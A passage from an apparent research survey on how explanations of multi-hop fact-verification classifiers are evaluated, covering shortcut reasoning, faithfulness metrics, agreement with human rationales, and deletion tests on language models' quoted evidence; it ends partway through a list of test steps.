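The intercept covers what the evidence doesn't explain, such as the wording of the claim or a default label. For classifiers that can be tested this way, Bussotti and colleagues find that the two methods often identify relevant evidence better than the systems' built-in explainers.

Adding up contributions is a poor fit for multi-hop evidence, however. If the earlier "and" and "or" classifiers both give a probability of 0.95 whenever their condition is met, SHAP gives A and B a contribution of 0.225 each for both classifiers, with an intercept of 0.50. Its explanation is therefore the same whether or not the classifier has to combine A and B.

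## What do the criteria show when the classifier does not combine its evidence?

People design multi-hop datasets so that a reader must combine several facts to reach the right answer. A classifier may still reach it through a shortcut, such as a single sentence, the wording of the claim, or facts it learned in earlier training. An explanation should reveal the shortcut, but the usual tests can give identical scores to a classifier that takes one and a classifier that combines its evidence.

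### Questions that need only one passage

The claims in HoVer come from HotpotQA, which pairs each question with ten paragraphs, two of them supposedly necessary to answer it. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese reserve protects. A reader is meant to use the reserve to identify the bonobo, then find the bonobo's old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can answer without using the reserve.

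Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately, so it can't combine evidence from two of them. It reached an F1 of 67, within three points of the best system on the public leaderboard. Graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82 when one of the two necessary paragraphs was missing. Min and colleagues also examined 100 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared name and judged that only 27 required both paragraphs.

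Harder distractors were of limited help. Distractor paragraphs chosen to fool the model cut its F1 to 47, but after retraining on such paragraphs it scored 60, still without combining evidence.

The bonobo trick works less well for claims, because a claim already states its answer and the classifier has to check it. But the classifier can still check only part of the claim. In the Panax example, it might answer "supports" because E3 and E4 both describe a plant genus, without using E1 to confirm that Carpentaria is the right genus.

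MultiRC's true-or-false labels make it closer to fact verification, and its annotators marked at least two sentences as necessary for every question. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) had BERT judge each answer from one sentence at a time, and once from the question and answer alone. The model outputs its most confident label and presents the sentence that produced it as the rationale. Its macro-F1 averaged 65.2, compared with 67.3 for a BERT model that read the whole passage.

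Two models with similar averages could be right about different items. Glockner and colleagues therefore trained three single-sentence models, grouped 4,848 test items by how many of the three got them right, and scored the full-passage model on each group. They also scored a very simple model whose only inputs are the number of words one sentence shares with the question and the number it shares with the answer.

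| Single-sentence models that were right | Test items | F1, BERT with the whole passage | F1, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,314 | 93.3 | 69.7 |
| Two | 1,114 | 65.7 | 45.2 |
| One | 779 | 43.9 | 37.5 |
| None | 641 | 11.8 | 28.8 |

If the full-passage model combined sentences, it should do well on the last group, the items that no single-sentence model can solve. It did far worse than guessing, so it was mostly making the same mistakes as the single-sentence models. Some of these items may have wrong labels, but that can't explain the steady decline across all four groups.

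Training on human-marked sentences made the rationales look much better without making the model multi-hop. Among answers that the best single-sentence model correctly called false, this training raised the share of its selected sentences that annotators had also marked from 36% to 80%. Average macro-F1 on the labels rose only from 65.2 to 67.4.

### Right answers from disconnected facts

A model can also use every necessary fact without connecting them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, call this disconnected reasoning and test for it as follows:

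1. Split the necessary facts into two groups.
2. Run the model once without the first group and once without the second.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers.

If that answer is right for at least one way of splitting the facts into two groups, the model could have answered without connecting the groups. Two facts allow one split, three allow three, and four allow seven. XLNet, a 2019 language model, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but disconnected reasoning could achieve all but 17.5 points of that score. The remainder was roughly the same for a much simpler neural network, so nearly all of XLNet's advantage came from better disconnected reasoning.

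The test shows what a model can do with partial evidence, which may differ from what it does with all the evidence. It would count a model as disconnected even if the model connects the facts when it has both and only guesses when it has one, as long as it guesses correctly. Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that the test is unfair to models that already know one of the facts. A lucky guess is much more likely with only two labels, as in HoVer, than in question answering, so the same procedure would exaggerate the problem in two-label tasks.

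One remedy for disconnected reasoning is to add copies of each question with a necessary fact missing. A model gets credit only if it recognises every incomplete copy as insufficient and the complete one as sufficient. This lowered the answer F1 that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

### Labels that the claim gives away

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER claims without any evidence. It labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three labels. Annotators had often made false claims by negating true ones, so phrases such as "did not" and "failed to" are strong indicators of the "refutes" label.

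To remove these cues, Schuster and colleagues wrote new claims and evidence so that each claim appears once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence. The evidence for "Tim Roth is an American actor", for example, is a biography altered to match. A classifier that reads only the claim can't beat 50% on such a set. BERT trained on claims with evidence scored 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs and 58.3% on the newly written ones. Some of the drop may come from evidence that contradicts what BERT learned from Wikipedia, but relying on that knowledge is also a shortcut.

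*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, on a version of FEVER reduced to "supports" and "refutes", reaches 79.1% accuracy from the claim alone and 92.2% from the claim and evidence. On LIAR-PLUS, the claim-only model did better than the one that also received a second sentence. This is worrying for work that uses LIAR-PLUS to evaluate explanations, although the ten sentences per claim in Si and colleagues' version may be more useful.

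*Causal Walk* (2024) describes a way to correct for the claim by subtracting a claim-only model's output from the output of a model that reads both claim and evidence. Anyone explaining the result would have to run the deletion tests on the corrected output, because it determines the verdict.

### Perfect scores for the wrong reason

Suppose people need sentences A and B to verify a claim, but the classifier has learned to use only A. It gives its label a probability of 0.95 whenever A is present and 0.50 otherwise. A third sentence, C, is useless.

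| Rationale | Probability with rationale alone | Probability without rationale | Sufficiency (small is good) | Comprehensiveness (large is good) | Match with annotated evidence (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| {A, B} | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| {B} | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.67 |

The accurate explanation is {A}, although it will look incomplete to anyone who knows the subject. {A, B} looks right but wrongly suggests that the classifier combined A and B. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't distinguish {A} from {A, B}, and neither can fidelity, which is 0 for both if the logits depend only on A. The formal definition doesn't rule out {A, B} either, because the prediction depends only on text inside it. A tester has to delete B alone to find the difference, and doing so leaves the probability at 0.95.

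Agreement with annotators favours the wrong explanation here. In an explainer trained like CURE, fidelity would not favour {A} over {A, B}, and the loss for human labels would favour {A, B}. Only the length penalty would favour {A}. Training on annotated evidence can therefore hide a shortcut without reducing fidelity. A select-then-predict model has the same weakness if its first part selects both sentences and its second part uses only A.

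A classifier that reads only the claim is an even harder case. Deletion tests leave the claim in place, so the output never changes:

p(x) = p(R alone) = p(x without R) = 0.95, for every rationale R

Every rationale, even an empty one or one made entirely of noise evidence, has perfect sufficiency and fidelity. Comprehensiveness is 0 for all of them, which is a warning sign, but Si and colleagues report fidelity without comprehensiveness. An explainer that had learned to copy the annotators could get perfect fidelity and consistency, and match the annotated evidence perfectly, even for a classifier that never used any evidence.

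Carton and colleagues' correction helps only in that its normalised scores become undefined. If the baseline keeps the claim and removes all the evidence, the null difference N is 0, and calculating the scores would require dividing by zero.

### Checks that expose a shortcut

Deleting one sentence at a time separates classifiers that the standard scores do not distinguish. In the table, each classifier gives 0.95 when its condition is met and 0.50 otherwise. A minimal rationale is a set of sentences that is enough for the verdict, but is no longer enough if any one sentence is removed.

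| Classifier | Without A | Without B | Without A and B | Minimal rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | {A, B} |
| Needs A or B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | {A} and {B} |
| Uses only A | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | {A} |
| Uses only the claim | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | the empty set |

For the first three classifiers, {A, B} has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.45, but it is minimal only for the first. Checking whether a three-sentence rationale is minimal takes three extra runs, one for each sentence dropped. A thorough tester would also drop pairs, because removing one sentence can change the effect of another.

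A minimal rationale can omit evidence the classifier used, since the "or" classifier may have used both sentences. Minimality is also misleading for negative labels. When Glockner and colleagues removed the human-marked sentences from MultiRC passages, BERT still recognised 82% of the false answers but only 28% of the true ones. It apparently labelled answers false when it found no support for them, which is reasonable. In HoVer, too, "not supported" is the right verdict when there is no evidence, so an empty minimal rationale suggests a shortcut only if the verdict was "supports".

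A claim-only baseline can be a separate model trained on the claims or the original classifier run without evidence. The separate model measures how well the claims alone predict the labels in the dataset. Running the original classifier without evidence measures how that classifier behaves, but on a kind of input it may never have seen in training. On HoVer, Jiang and colleagues' separately trained claim-only model beat chance but did much worse than the model given evidence, so the evidence clearly matters for some claims. The gap doesn't identify which ones, so to check a particular claim, a tester needs to run the original classifier without evidence.

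Swapping the evidence while keeping the claim avoids empty inputs. A classifier that uses its evidence should change its verdict when contrary evidence replaces supporting evidence. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) used such swaps on FEVER. Classifiers that could use the claim's text reached about 84% accuracy but changed their verdicts less readily than those that could use only the evidence.

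### Do current models still take shortcuts?

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on standard question-answering benchmarks by deleting the evidence for one step at a time. For the questions a model answers correctly with the full text, its behavioural necessity rate is the average share of steps whose deletion makes the answer wrong. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of irrelevant text.

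| Dataset | Behavioural necessity rate | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, irrelevant text deleted | Accuracy, one step deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |

On HotpotQA, correct answers stayed correct after about five out of six deletions. The figure for MuSiQue is more surprising, because *MuSiQue* (2021) builds its questions from simpler ones to require connected reasoning.

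The rate would be 100% for the "and" classifier, 50% for the one that uses only A, and 0% for both the "or" classifier and the claim-only one. A low rate therefore doesn't show whether a model reached the answer from other evidence in the text or remembered it.

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and added complete chains of facts leading to wrong answers. The necessity rate rose to 94.4%, and the models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly. In a smaller experiment on 73 questions, the rate was 23% for the originals, 58% with the renamed and rewritten evidence, and 91% with the false chains added. These models can therefore follow several steps when a question requires it, but the original questions often didn't, so a correct answer to one of them is weak evidence that the model did so.

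The recent measurements for claim verification mostly use smaller models. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models HoVer claims with and without the annotated evidence. Qwen3-32B scored 64% from the claim alone and 65% with the evidence. On FEVEROUS, evidence improved the five models by 14 to 20 points. It seems more likely that Qwen3-32B failed to combine the HoVer evidence than that it could already answer without it, because 65% is a poor score for a task with two labels.

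Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, compared two evidence-retrieval systems on 7,890 FEVEROUS claims, using four trained DeBERTa classifiers. The better system raised the share of claims with a complete set of annotated evidence from 43.2% to 55.1%, but verdict accuracy rose only from 68.1% to 70.0%. With the weaker system, the classifiers were right and had submitted complete evidence for 32.4% of claims. That implies an accuracy of about 75% on claims with complete evidence and 63% on the rest. Guessing between two labels accounts for much of the 63%, and some incomplete sets may have contained other good evidence. Still, more than half of the correct verdicts came without a complete set, and a benchmark that scores only verdicts would count them as successes.

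In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences that a language model cited for its verdict, asked for a new verdict, and repeated this for several rounds. The models often kept their verdicts when they should have switched to "not enough information". Some of the kept verdicts may be legitimate, since FEVER's annotators didn't mark every sentence that could settle a claim. Deng and colleagues also train a model to abstain once the evidence is gone. They first have three other models look for unmarked evidence, so that training doesn't penalize a verdict that the remaining text still supports.

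How a classifier responds to a missing hop depends heavily on the examples of insufficient evidence it was trained on. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained classifiers whose only examples of insufficient evidence contained a fixed "no evidence" marker. In their HoVer experiment, the classifier recognised the marker with an F1 of 1.000, but scored 0.000 when the evidence was real and one hop was missing. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, on scientific claims. Before fine-tuning, it recognised 96% of 54 human-checked cases of related but insufficient evidence. It recognised 1% after fine-tuning on the marker alone, and 86% after fine-tuning on a mixture of cases.

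Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed smaller pieces of evidence in an earlier study, *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*. Models detected a missing date in 63% of cases but a missing adverbial modifier in only 21%.

These behaviours can distort a deletion test. Suppose a claim's only evidence is sentences A and B, and the classifier treats any text as sufficient evidence but an empty evidence field as insufficient. Deleting either sentence then leaves the verdict unchanged, while deleting both changes it. These results match those of the "or" classifier, so a tester would wrongly conclude that A and B are each sufficient. Replacing both sentences with unrelated text, instead of deleting them, would expose the mistake.

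## When do the criteria disagree with human judgement?

A faithful explanation can look absurd if the classifier is poor, while an explanation that copies the text annotators chose can look excellent regardless of how the classifier reached its decision. Researchers measure plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, by comparing the rationale with text that people marked, asking people to work out the label from the rationale alone, or asking them to rate the explanation.

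### Measuring plausibility

Overlap with the annotated evidence is the easiest measure to compute. Suppose an explainer selects E1, E4 and E5 for the Panax claim, and the annotators marked E1, E3 and E4. Two of the explainer's three sentences match, so precision is 0.67. Those two are also two of the annotators' three, so recall is 0.67. F1, which combines precision and recall, is therefore 0.67 as well.

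DeYoung and colleagues considered exact matching too harsh for passages of words, since a single extra word breaks a match. They divide the number of words the two passages share by the number that appear in either, and count a match if the result is above 0.5. If an annotator marked a 20-word sentence and the explainer marked 12 of those words in a row, the result is 0.6 and the passage counts as a match. Marking only eight would give 0.4 and no match, even if they were the eight that mattered. For explainers that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues try every cut-off and report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

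*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) treats this kind of agreement as a practical measure of how convincing a rationale is. With multi-hop evidence, agreement and persuasiveness can diverge. A rationale of E2, E4 and E5 takes the detour through the islands and might well convince a careful reader, but its F1 is only 0.33. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, criticises the standard overlap measures for failing to recognise equivalent meanings, using fixed thresholds and ignoring degrees of importance.

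Annotators also disagree with each other. When DeYoung and colleagues re-annotated samples of two datasets, their annotations matched the existing ones with an F1 of 0.75 on MultiRC and 0.87 on FEVER (from only 24 documents). An explainer that scored far above 0.75 on MultiRC would probably be reproducing the habits of particular annotators.

Human accuracy is the share of labels people choose correctly when they read only the rationale. It is closer to what users need, and it credits any text that is enough for a person, including the detour. However, it costs more and depends on what the readers already know. Ratings can cover qualities that the other measures miss, such as readability, but the results depend heavily on the question raters are asked.

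### Is plausibility evidence of faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a convincing explanation isn't necessarily faithful. One of their examples is an explainer that learns to write reasons from ones that people wrote. This training makes it better at producing what people would write, but doesn't tie its output to the classifier. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points out that people, too, can give convincing reasons for a choice even after an experimenter has secretly switched its outcome.

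Scores reported by Si and colleagues support the argument. They list three systems that match the human-annotated sentences in HoVer almost equally well. Two of them are Pipeline, which trains an explainer on human-annotated sentences and a separate classifier on the explainer's output, and LR, a 2022 method that also learns from human rationales.

| System | Match with annotated sentences (F1) | Verdict accuracy |
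|---|---|---|
| LR | 0.942 | 51.1% |
| Pipeline | 0.943 | 62.6% |
| CURE | 0.938 | 77.0% |

LR finds the evidence as well as the others do, but its verdicts are barely more accurate than guessing. An explainer can evidently learn which sentences people mark as evidence without the classifier learning to predict the right verdict from them.

The criteria and human judgement can also rank explanation methods in opposite orders. On MultiRC, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights agreed better with human rationales than LIME did, with an AUPRC of 0.244 against 0.208 (random scores got 0.186), but LIME scored far better on comprehensiveness. This reversal did not occur on FEVER, where LIME led on both measures and attention agreed with human rationales slightly less than random scores did.

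In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) compared the right and wrong predictions of a model trained partly on human rationales. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When it was wrong, its rationales still matched the human ones with an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.80 when it was right. Sufficiency worsened from 0.05 for right predictions to 0.16 for wrong ones. They infer that the model doesn't rely strongly on the human-like rationale when it makes a mistake. But comprehensiveness hardly changed (0.33 and 0.31), so the rationale seems to have mattered about as much as before. Sufficiency may have worsened because text outside the rationale mattered more.

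### When overlap is still worth measuring

People usually defend comparing explanations with human rationales by saying that classifiers should be right for the right reasons, and that the rationales show what those reasons are. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, uses human rationales for this purpose. It also warns against calling the overlap between explanations and rationales "accuracy", because a human rationale may not contain the model's reasoning.

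Low overlap with human rationales is informative about a classifier, and high overlap is reassuring, only if the explanation has first been shown to be faithful. If the classifier skips a hop, a faithful explanation reveals this by overlapping imperfectly with the annotators' rationale, while an explainer trained to copy the annotators hides it.

Overlap with the annotated evidence can also be the goal in itself. A journalist who wants the sentences that settle a claim may not care which ones the classifier used. The explainer is then a search tool, and the annotated evidence is a reasonable standard for it, although it should also get credit for finding other evidence that settles the claim.

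*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, keeps plausibility as a requirement because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. Easier interpretation is clearly good, but acceptance is good only if the explanation deserves it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the convincing explanation that comes with it for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious patterns or on evidence that doesn't support its answer.

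### People reading FRESH's rationales

FRESH is faithful by design in the usual sense, because its predictor receives only the rationale. To test whether its rationales were also plausible, Jain and colleagues gave people rationales for 100 MultiRC items and asked them whether the proposed answer was true. They had three people judge each rationale, taking the majority answer. The participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the readability of the text from 1 to 5.

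| Source of the rationale | People's accuracy | Confidence | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 87% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| FRESH, one passage | 69% | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, separate words | 65% | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| Lei and colleagues' design, one passage | 57% | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues' design, separate words | 66% | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| Random passage | 65% | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random words | 58% | 2.56 | 2.39 |

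People got four more items right with FRESH's best rationales than with random passages. With 100 items, a difference that small could easily be chance, and people were slightly more confident with the random passages. Length doesn't explain the gap between FRESH's rationales and the human ones, because FRESH selected 20% of each passage and the annotators marked 18% on average.

Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH's rationales are "reasonably plausible". This seems generous for MultiRC but is fair for their other task, film reviews, where people reached 92% with FRESH's passages, 84% with random ones and 99% with human rationales. A review expresses its opinion in many places, so a random passage often reveals it, whereas answering a MultiRC question requires particular sentences.

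FRESH's poor result on MultiRC doesn't count against its faithfulness. Given the same kind of text as the human readers, its predictor did about as badly as they did, with a macro-F1 of 0.67. The simplest explanation is that the selected passages often lacked the answer, so both the people and the predictor had to guess, which a more plausible rationale would have hidden.

### Ten human rights cases

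In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked legal experts to judge explanations of a classifier's predictions about whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The task is long-document classification, not multi-hop fact verification. The classifier is based on LEGAL-BERT, reads cases averaging about 4,300 tokens, and reached an F1 of 0.77.

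They tested two explainers, MaRC and ISR. MaRC, Brinner and Zarrieß's method, adjusts a mask step by step. ISR runs several explanation methods on each case and keeps the rationale that changes the prediction most when masked. One expert then read only the extracted text for ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. For each case, the expert decided whether the text supported a finding of violation and whether it was enough to reach that finding.

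| Explainer | Normalised sufficiency (large is good) | Normalised comprehensiveness (large is good) | Classifier's F1 from the rationale alone | Cases that failed both expert criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 9 of 10 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | not judged |
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | not judged |

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from the experts' reasons, despite strong faithfulness scores. MaRC's scores are strong, but it searches for rationales that are sufficient and comprehensive, so it should do well on those measures. ISR's sufficiency is close to that of random scores. The measures also disagree with each other. Attention weights kept the classifier's verdicts most accurate, although their normalised scores were near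 or below random. ISR beat MaRC in a test that removes text and retrains the classifier.

The experts complained mostly about form. Many of the extracted pieces were broken snippets such as "stated that, based", or dates and paragraph numbers without context. A second expert, who knew that the court had found a violation, selected rationales by hand and mostly chose whole paragraphs. These human rationales had 91 pieces totalling 3,959 tokens, while MaRC's had 168 pieces totalling 5,183 tokens. An expert can't recognise a good legal reason in half a clause, even if the classifier relied on the sentence around it.

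The study shows that rationales can score high on faithfulness and still be useless to an expert, which matters for anyone who wants to use them in court. The study is weaker evidence about the classifier's reasons, because the fragments may misrepresent those too. The exact failure rates mean little because one expert judged ten cases. Namazov and colleagues say that cost ruled out a larger sample.

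They also tested whether language models could replace the expert. The best of three open models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached an agreement of 0.40 on whether the rationales were enough, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be anywhere from barely above chance to quite good. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

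### CURE and its annotators

CURE was trained on the annotators' sentence labels, so one would expect it to match them. How much it improves on an explainer that marks every sentence depends on the dataset. Going by the average share of annotated sentences, such an explainer would get an F1 of about 0.76 on HoVer, 0.56 on LIAR-PLUS and 0.67 on PolitiHop. CURE scores 0.94, 0.68 and 0.69, so on PolitiHop it is barely better than marking every sentence.

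Si and colleagues compared CURE with three annotators' word-level labels for 150 HoVer claims. The annotators' agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

| Explainer | Rank correlation with human marks | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| VMASK | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
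| SHAP | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

CURE is clearly the best here, but its precision of 0.67 needs careful interpretation. CURE keeps about half of the words in HoVer and the annotators kept a fifth, so the annotators can have kept at most about 40% of the words CURE keeps. The published figure is presumably an average of agreement on the words to keep and agreement on the words to drop. With that average, an explainer that marked half of the words at random would get an F1 of about 0.45.

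The consistency score, which Si and colleagues' 2024 paper calls noiselessness, also measures plausibility when they calculate it with the annotated sentences. Suppose an explainer marks 30% of the words in each of E2, E4 and E5. The annotators chose E1, E3 and E4, so the average share of marked words is 0.1 in their sentences and 0.3 in the others, and the score is 1 − 0.3/0.1 = −2. If they had chosen the detour instead, the score would be 1, even though the classifier and both masks would be the same.

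This version of the score is close to ordinary precision. If all sentences are equally long, CURE's score of 0.75 on HoVer means that about 86% of the words it marks lie in annotated sentences, compared with 61% for words marked at random.

Si and colleagues asked people to rate rationales for 50 claims. "Correctness" measured how well a reader could infer the true label from the marked words, and "faithfulness" measured how well a reader could infer the classifier's label from them. CURE scored highest on both, ahead of VMASK and DiffMask. A third rating measured freedom from irrelevant words, but it didn't cover irrelevant words outside the rationale sentences because annotators couldn't see them.

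The rating for faithfulness doesn't test faithfulness. Whenever the classifier is right, its label matches the true label, so the first two ratings measure the same thing. If the claims came from HoVer, where the classifier is right 80% of the time, the two labels would differ for only about ten of the 50 claims.

Forward simulation, an established method that asks people to predict a model's output, can favour unfaithful rationales and penalise faithful ones. If a classifier reads only the claim and an explainer copies the annotated evidence, readers would infer "supports" from that evidence and rate the rationale highly, although the classifier never used it. If another classifier rejects a claim because of one irrelevant word in the evidence, a faithful rationale would contain just that word, and readers who didn't know about the quirk couldn't guess the verdict. Limiting the exercise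 to cases the classifier gets wrong would help, because readers couldn't succeed just by working out the right answer. It would still test whether people can predict the classifier's output, which they might do from text the classifier never used.

### Human rationales that fail the tests

Carton and colleagues found that human rationales often don't do well on deletion tests, which is evidence against treating them as a gold standard for faithfulness too. They tested four kinds of classifier on six datasets, including MultiRC and FEVER. RoBERTa was the most accurate overall, but on five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests, two much simpler methods.

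Some disagreements are the annotator's fault. One FEVER claim is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The evidence first introduces *No Way Out* as Puff Daddy's debut album, then gives the date in a sentence beginning "It was released". The human rationale omits the album's title, and the classifier lost almost all its confidence when given the rationale alone. The annotator had presumably read the first sentence and knew what "it" meant. Annotators of multi-hop evidence could easily make the same mistake, since the linking sentence often seems too obvious to mark.

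In other cases the classifier is at fault. For a pair of sentences in which a man "sits" on a couch in one and is "laying" on it in the other, an annotator marked those two words as the contradiction. The two words are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the classifier's confidence fell sharply, apparently because it hadn't learned that they conflict. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the annotator left something out or the classifier missed something.

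The oddest result is on MultiRC, where keeping only the human rationale lowered RoBERTa's confidence by about 0.15 on average but raised its accuracy. One likely reason is that sufficiency is calculated for the label the classifier chose, even when that label is wrong. If the classifier gives a wrong label a probability of 0.9 on the full passage and 0.2 on the human-marked sentences, the rationale has corrected the mistake, but its sufficiency is 0.7, which is very poor. That score is right as a measure of faithfulness, because the marked sentences don't explain the mistake, but wrong as a measure of how useful they are.

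Carton and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on human rationales instead of full texts. When tested on rationales, this version did better than the one trained on full texts in four of the six datasets. Some of the apparent insufficiency therefore arises because classifiers are unfamiliar with short text. Judged by accuracy, the human rationales were good for FEVER and MultiRC and poor for two of the single-text tasks.

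### Does training on human rationales help?

Training the classifier on human rationales is more promising than training only the explainer on them, which doesn't change the classifier's reasons. Training the classifier might bring its reasons closer to people's, so that a rationale could be both faithful and plausible.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested this with four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters and 14 tasks drawn from six datasets. During training, an extra loss pulled the model's attention towards the human-marked words:

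total loss = label loss + attention loss

On average over three runs, this improved between six and eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. The gains were often too small or too variable to rely on. Only about ten of the 56 combinations of model and task passed the paper's check for consistent improvement, and five of those were for BERT. BERT's most striking gain was in recognising arguments, where its F1 improved by 14% on new topics but only 1% on topics seen in training. This fits the idea that human rationales steer a model away from cues that work only for familiar topics, but ModernBERT and the two GPT-style models didn't benefit in the same way on new topics.

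Sufficiency didn't predict where the training would help. For BERT, more sufficient rationales went with larger gains, but the correlation of −0.49 was based on only six tasks and could be due to chance. None of the tasks requires multi-hop reasoning.

The closest evidence for multi-hop tasks is mostly discouraging. Jain and colleagues found that adding human rationales when training FRESH's explainer helped slightly on a medical dataset but not on MultiRC. Glockner and colleagues found that training with human rationales made the selected sentences look much better but barely improved the predicted labels.

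Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained both the explainer and the classifier using human rationales together with sufficiency and comprehensiveness objectives. Overlap with the human rationales rose from an F1 of 0.25 to 0.79 and sufficiency improved from 0.21 to 0.06, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. On a different dataset for the same task, accuracy went from 74.7% to 74.1%. So training can make rationales much more plausible without worsening their faithfulness scores, but in this case it didn't make the model more accurate. The faithfulness gains are also hard to interpret because the training directly optimized those scores.

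### Faithful, plausible, both or neither

Suppose one classifier needs E1 and E4 for the Panax claim, as a good multi-hop classifier might, and a poor one answers "supports" just because E3 contains the word "Panax".

| Rationale | Example | What a user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | The good classifier, with E1 and E4 selected | Check the two sentences against their sources, and check that the verdict follows from them |
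| Faithful but implausible | The poor classifier, with E3 selected | Don't rely on the verdict, even though it happens to be right, and repair the classifier, not the explainer |
| Plausible but unfaithful | The poor classifier, with E1 and E4 selected | Use the sentences to check the claim, but don't take them as a reason to trust the classifier |
| Neither | The poor classifier, with E5 selected | Ignore the rationale and check the claim against the full evidence |

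When the good and poor classifiers both give E1 and E4 as their rationale, a reader who can't run the classifier can't tell which one produced it. It is safest for that reader to treat the sentences only as evidence about the claim. Someone who can run the classifier can delete E1 and E4 and see whether the verdict changes, which it won't with the poor classifier.

An implausible rationale is also worth testing before anyone blames the classifier. The selected text may be valid evidence that the annotators overlooked, like the detour through the islands. Or the explainer may have split a good reason into unreadable fragments, as may have happened in the human rights cases.

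## Do the criteria carry over to language models that quote their evidence?

In many fact-checking systems, one language model reads the claim and the passages, writes a verdict, and quotes or cites the passages that support it, with no separate explainer. A tester can treat the quotations as a rationale and compare them with the annotated evidence or delete them from the input. But the verdict doesn't necessarily depend on them, because the model has also read the text it doesn't quote and may have learned the answer in training.

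It also matters whether the model writes its verdict or its quotations first, because it writes one word at a time and each word can depend only on the input and the words before it. The verdict can therefore depend on the model's choice of quotations only if the quotations come first, and even then it doesn't have to. A verdict written first can still depend on the passages quoted later, since they are part of the input.

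*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that models explain themselves faithfully, which is that they generate the explanation without any information about how they made the prediction. It also argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit such explanations, partly because the same model's answers can differ between runs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more favourable evidence. In its experiments, a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. However, these results concern explanations in general, and this kind of test, called forward simulation, can favour unfaithful ones.

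### Deleting the quotations

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, ran deletion tests on the quotations of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were FEVER, hate speech detection and e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model for a label, quotations copied word for word from the input, and a short explanation.
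2. Find the quoted words in the input.
3. Replace them with a placeholder and ask for the label again.
4. Go back to the original input, replace everything except the quoted words, and ask once more.

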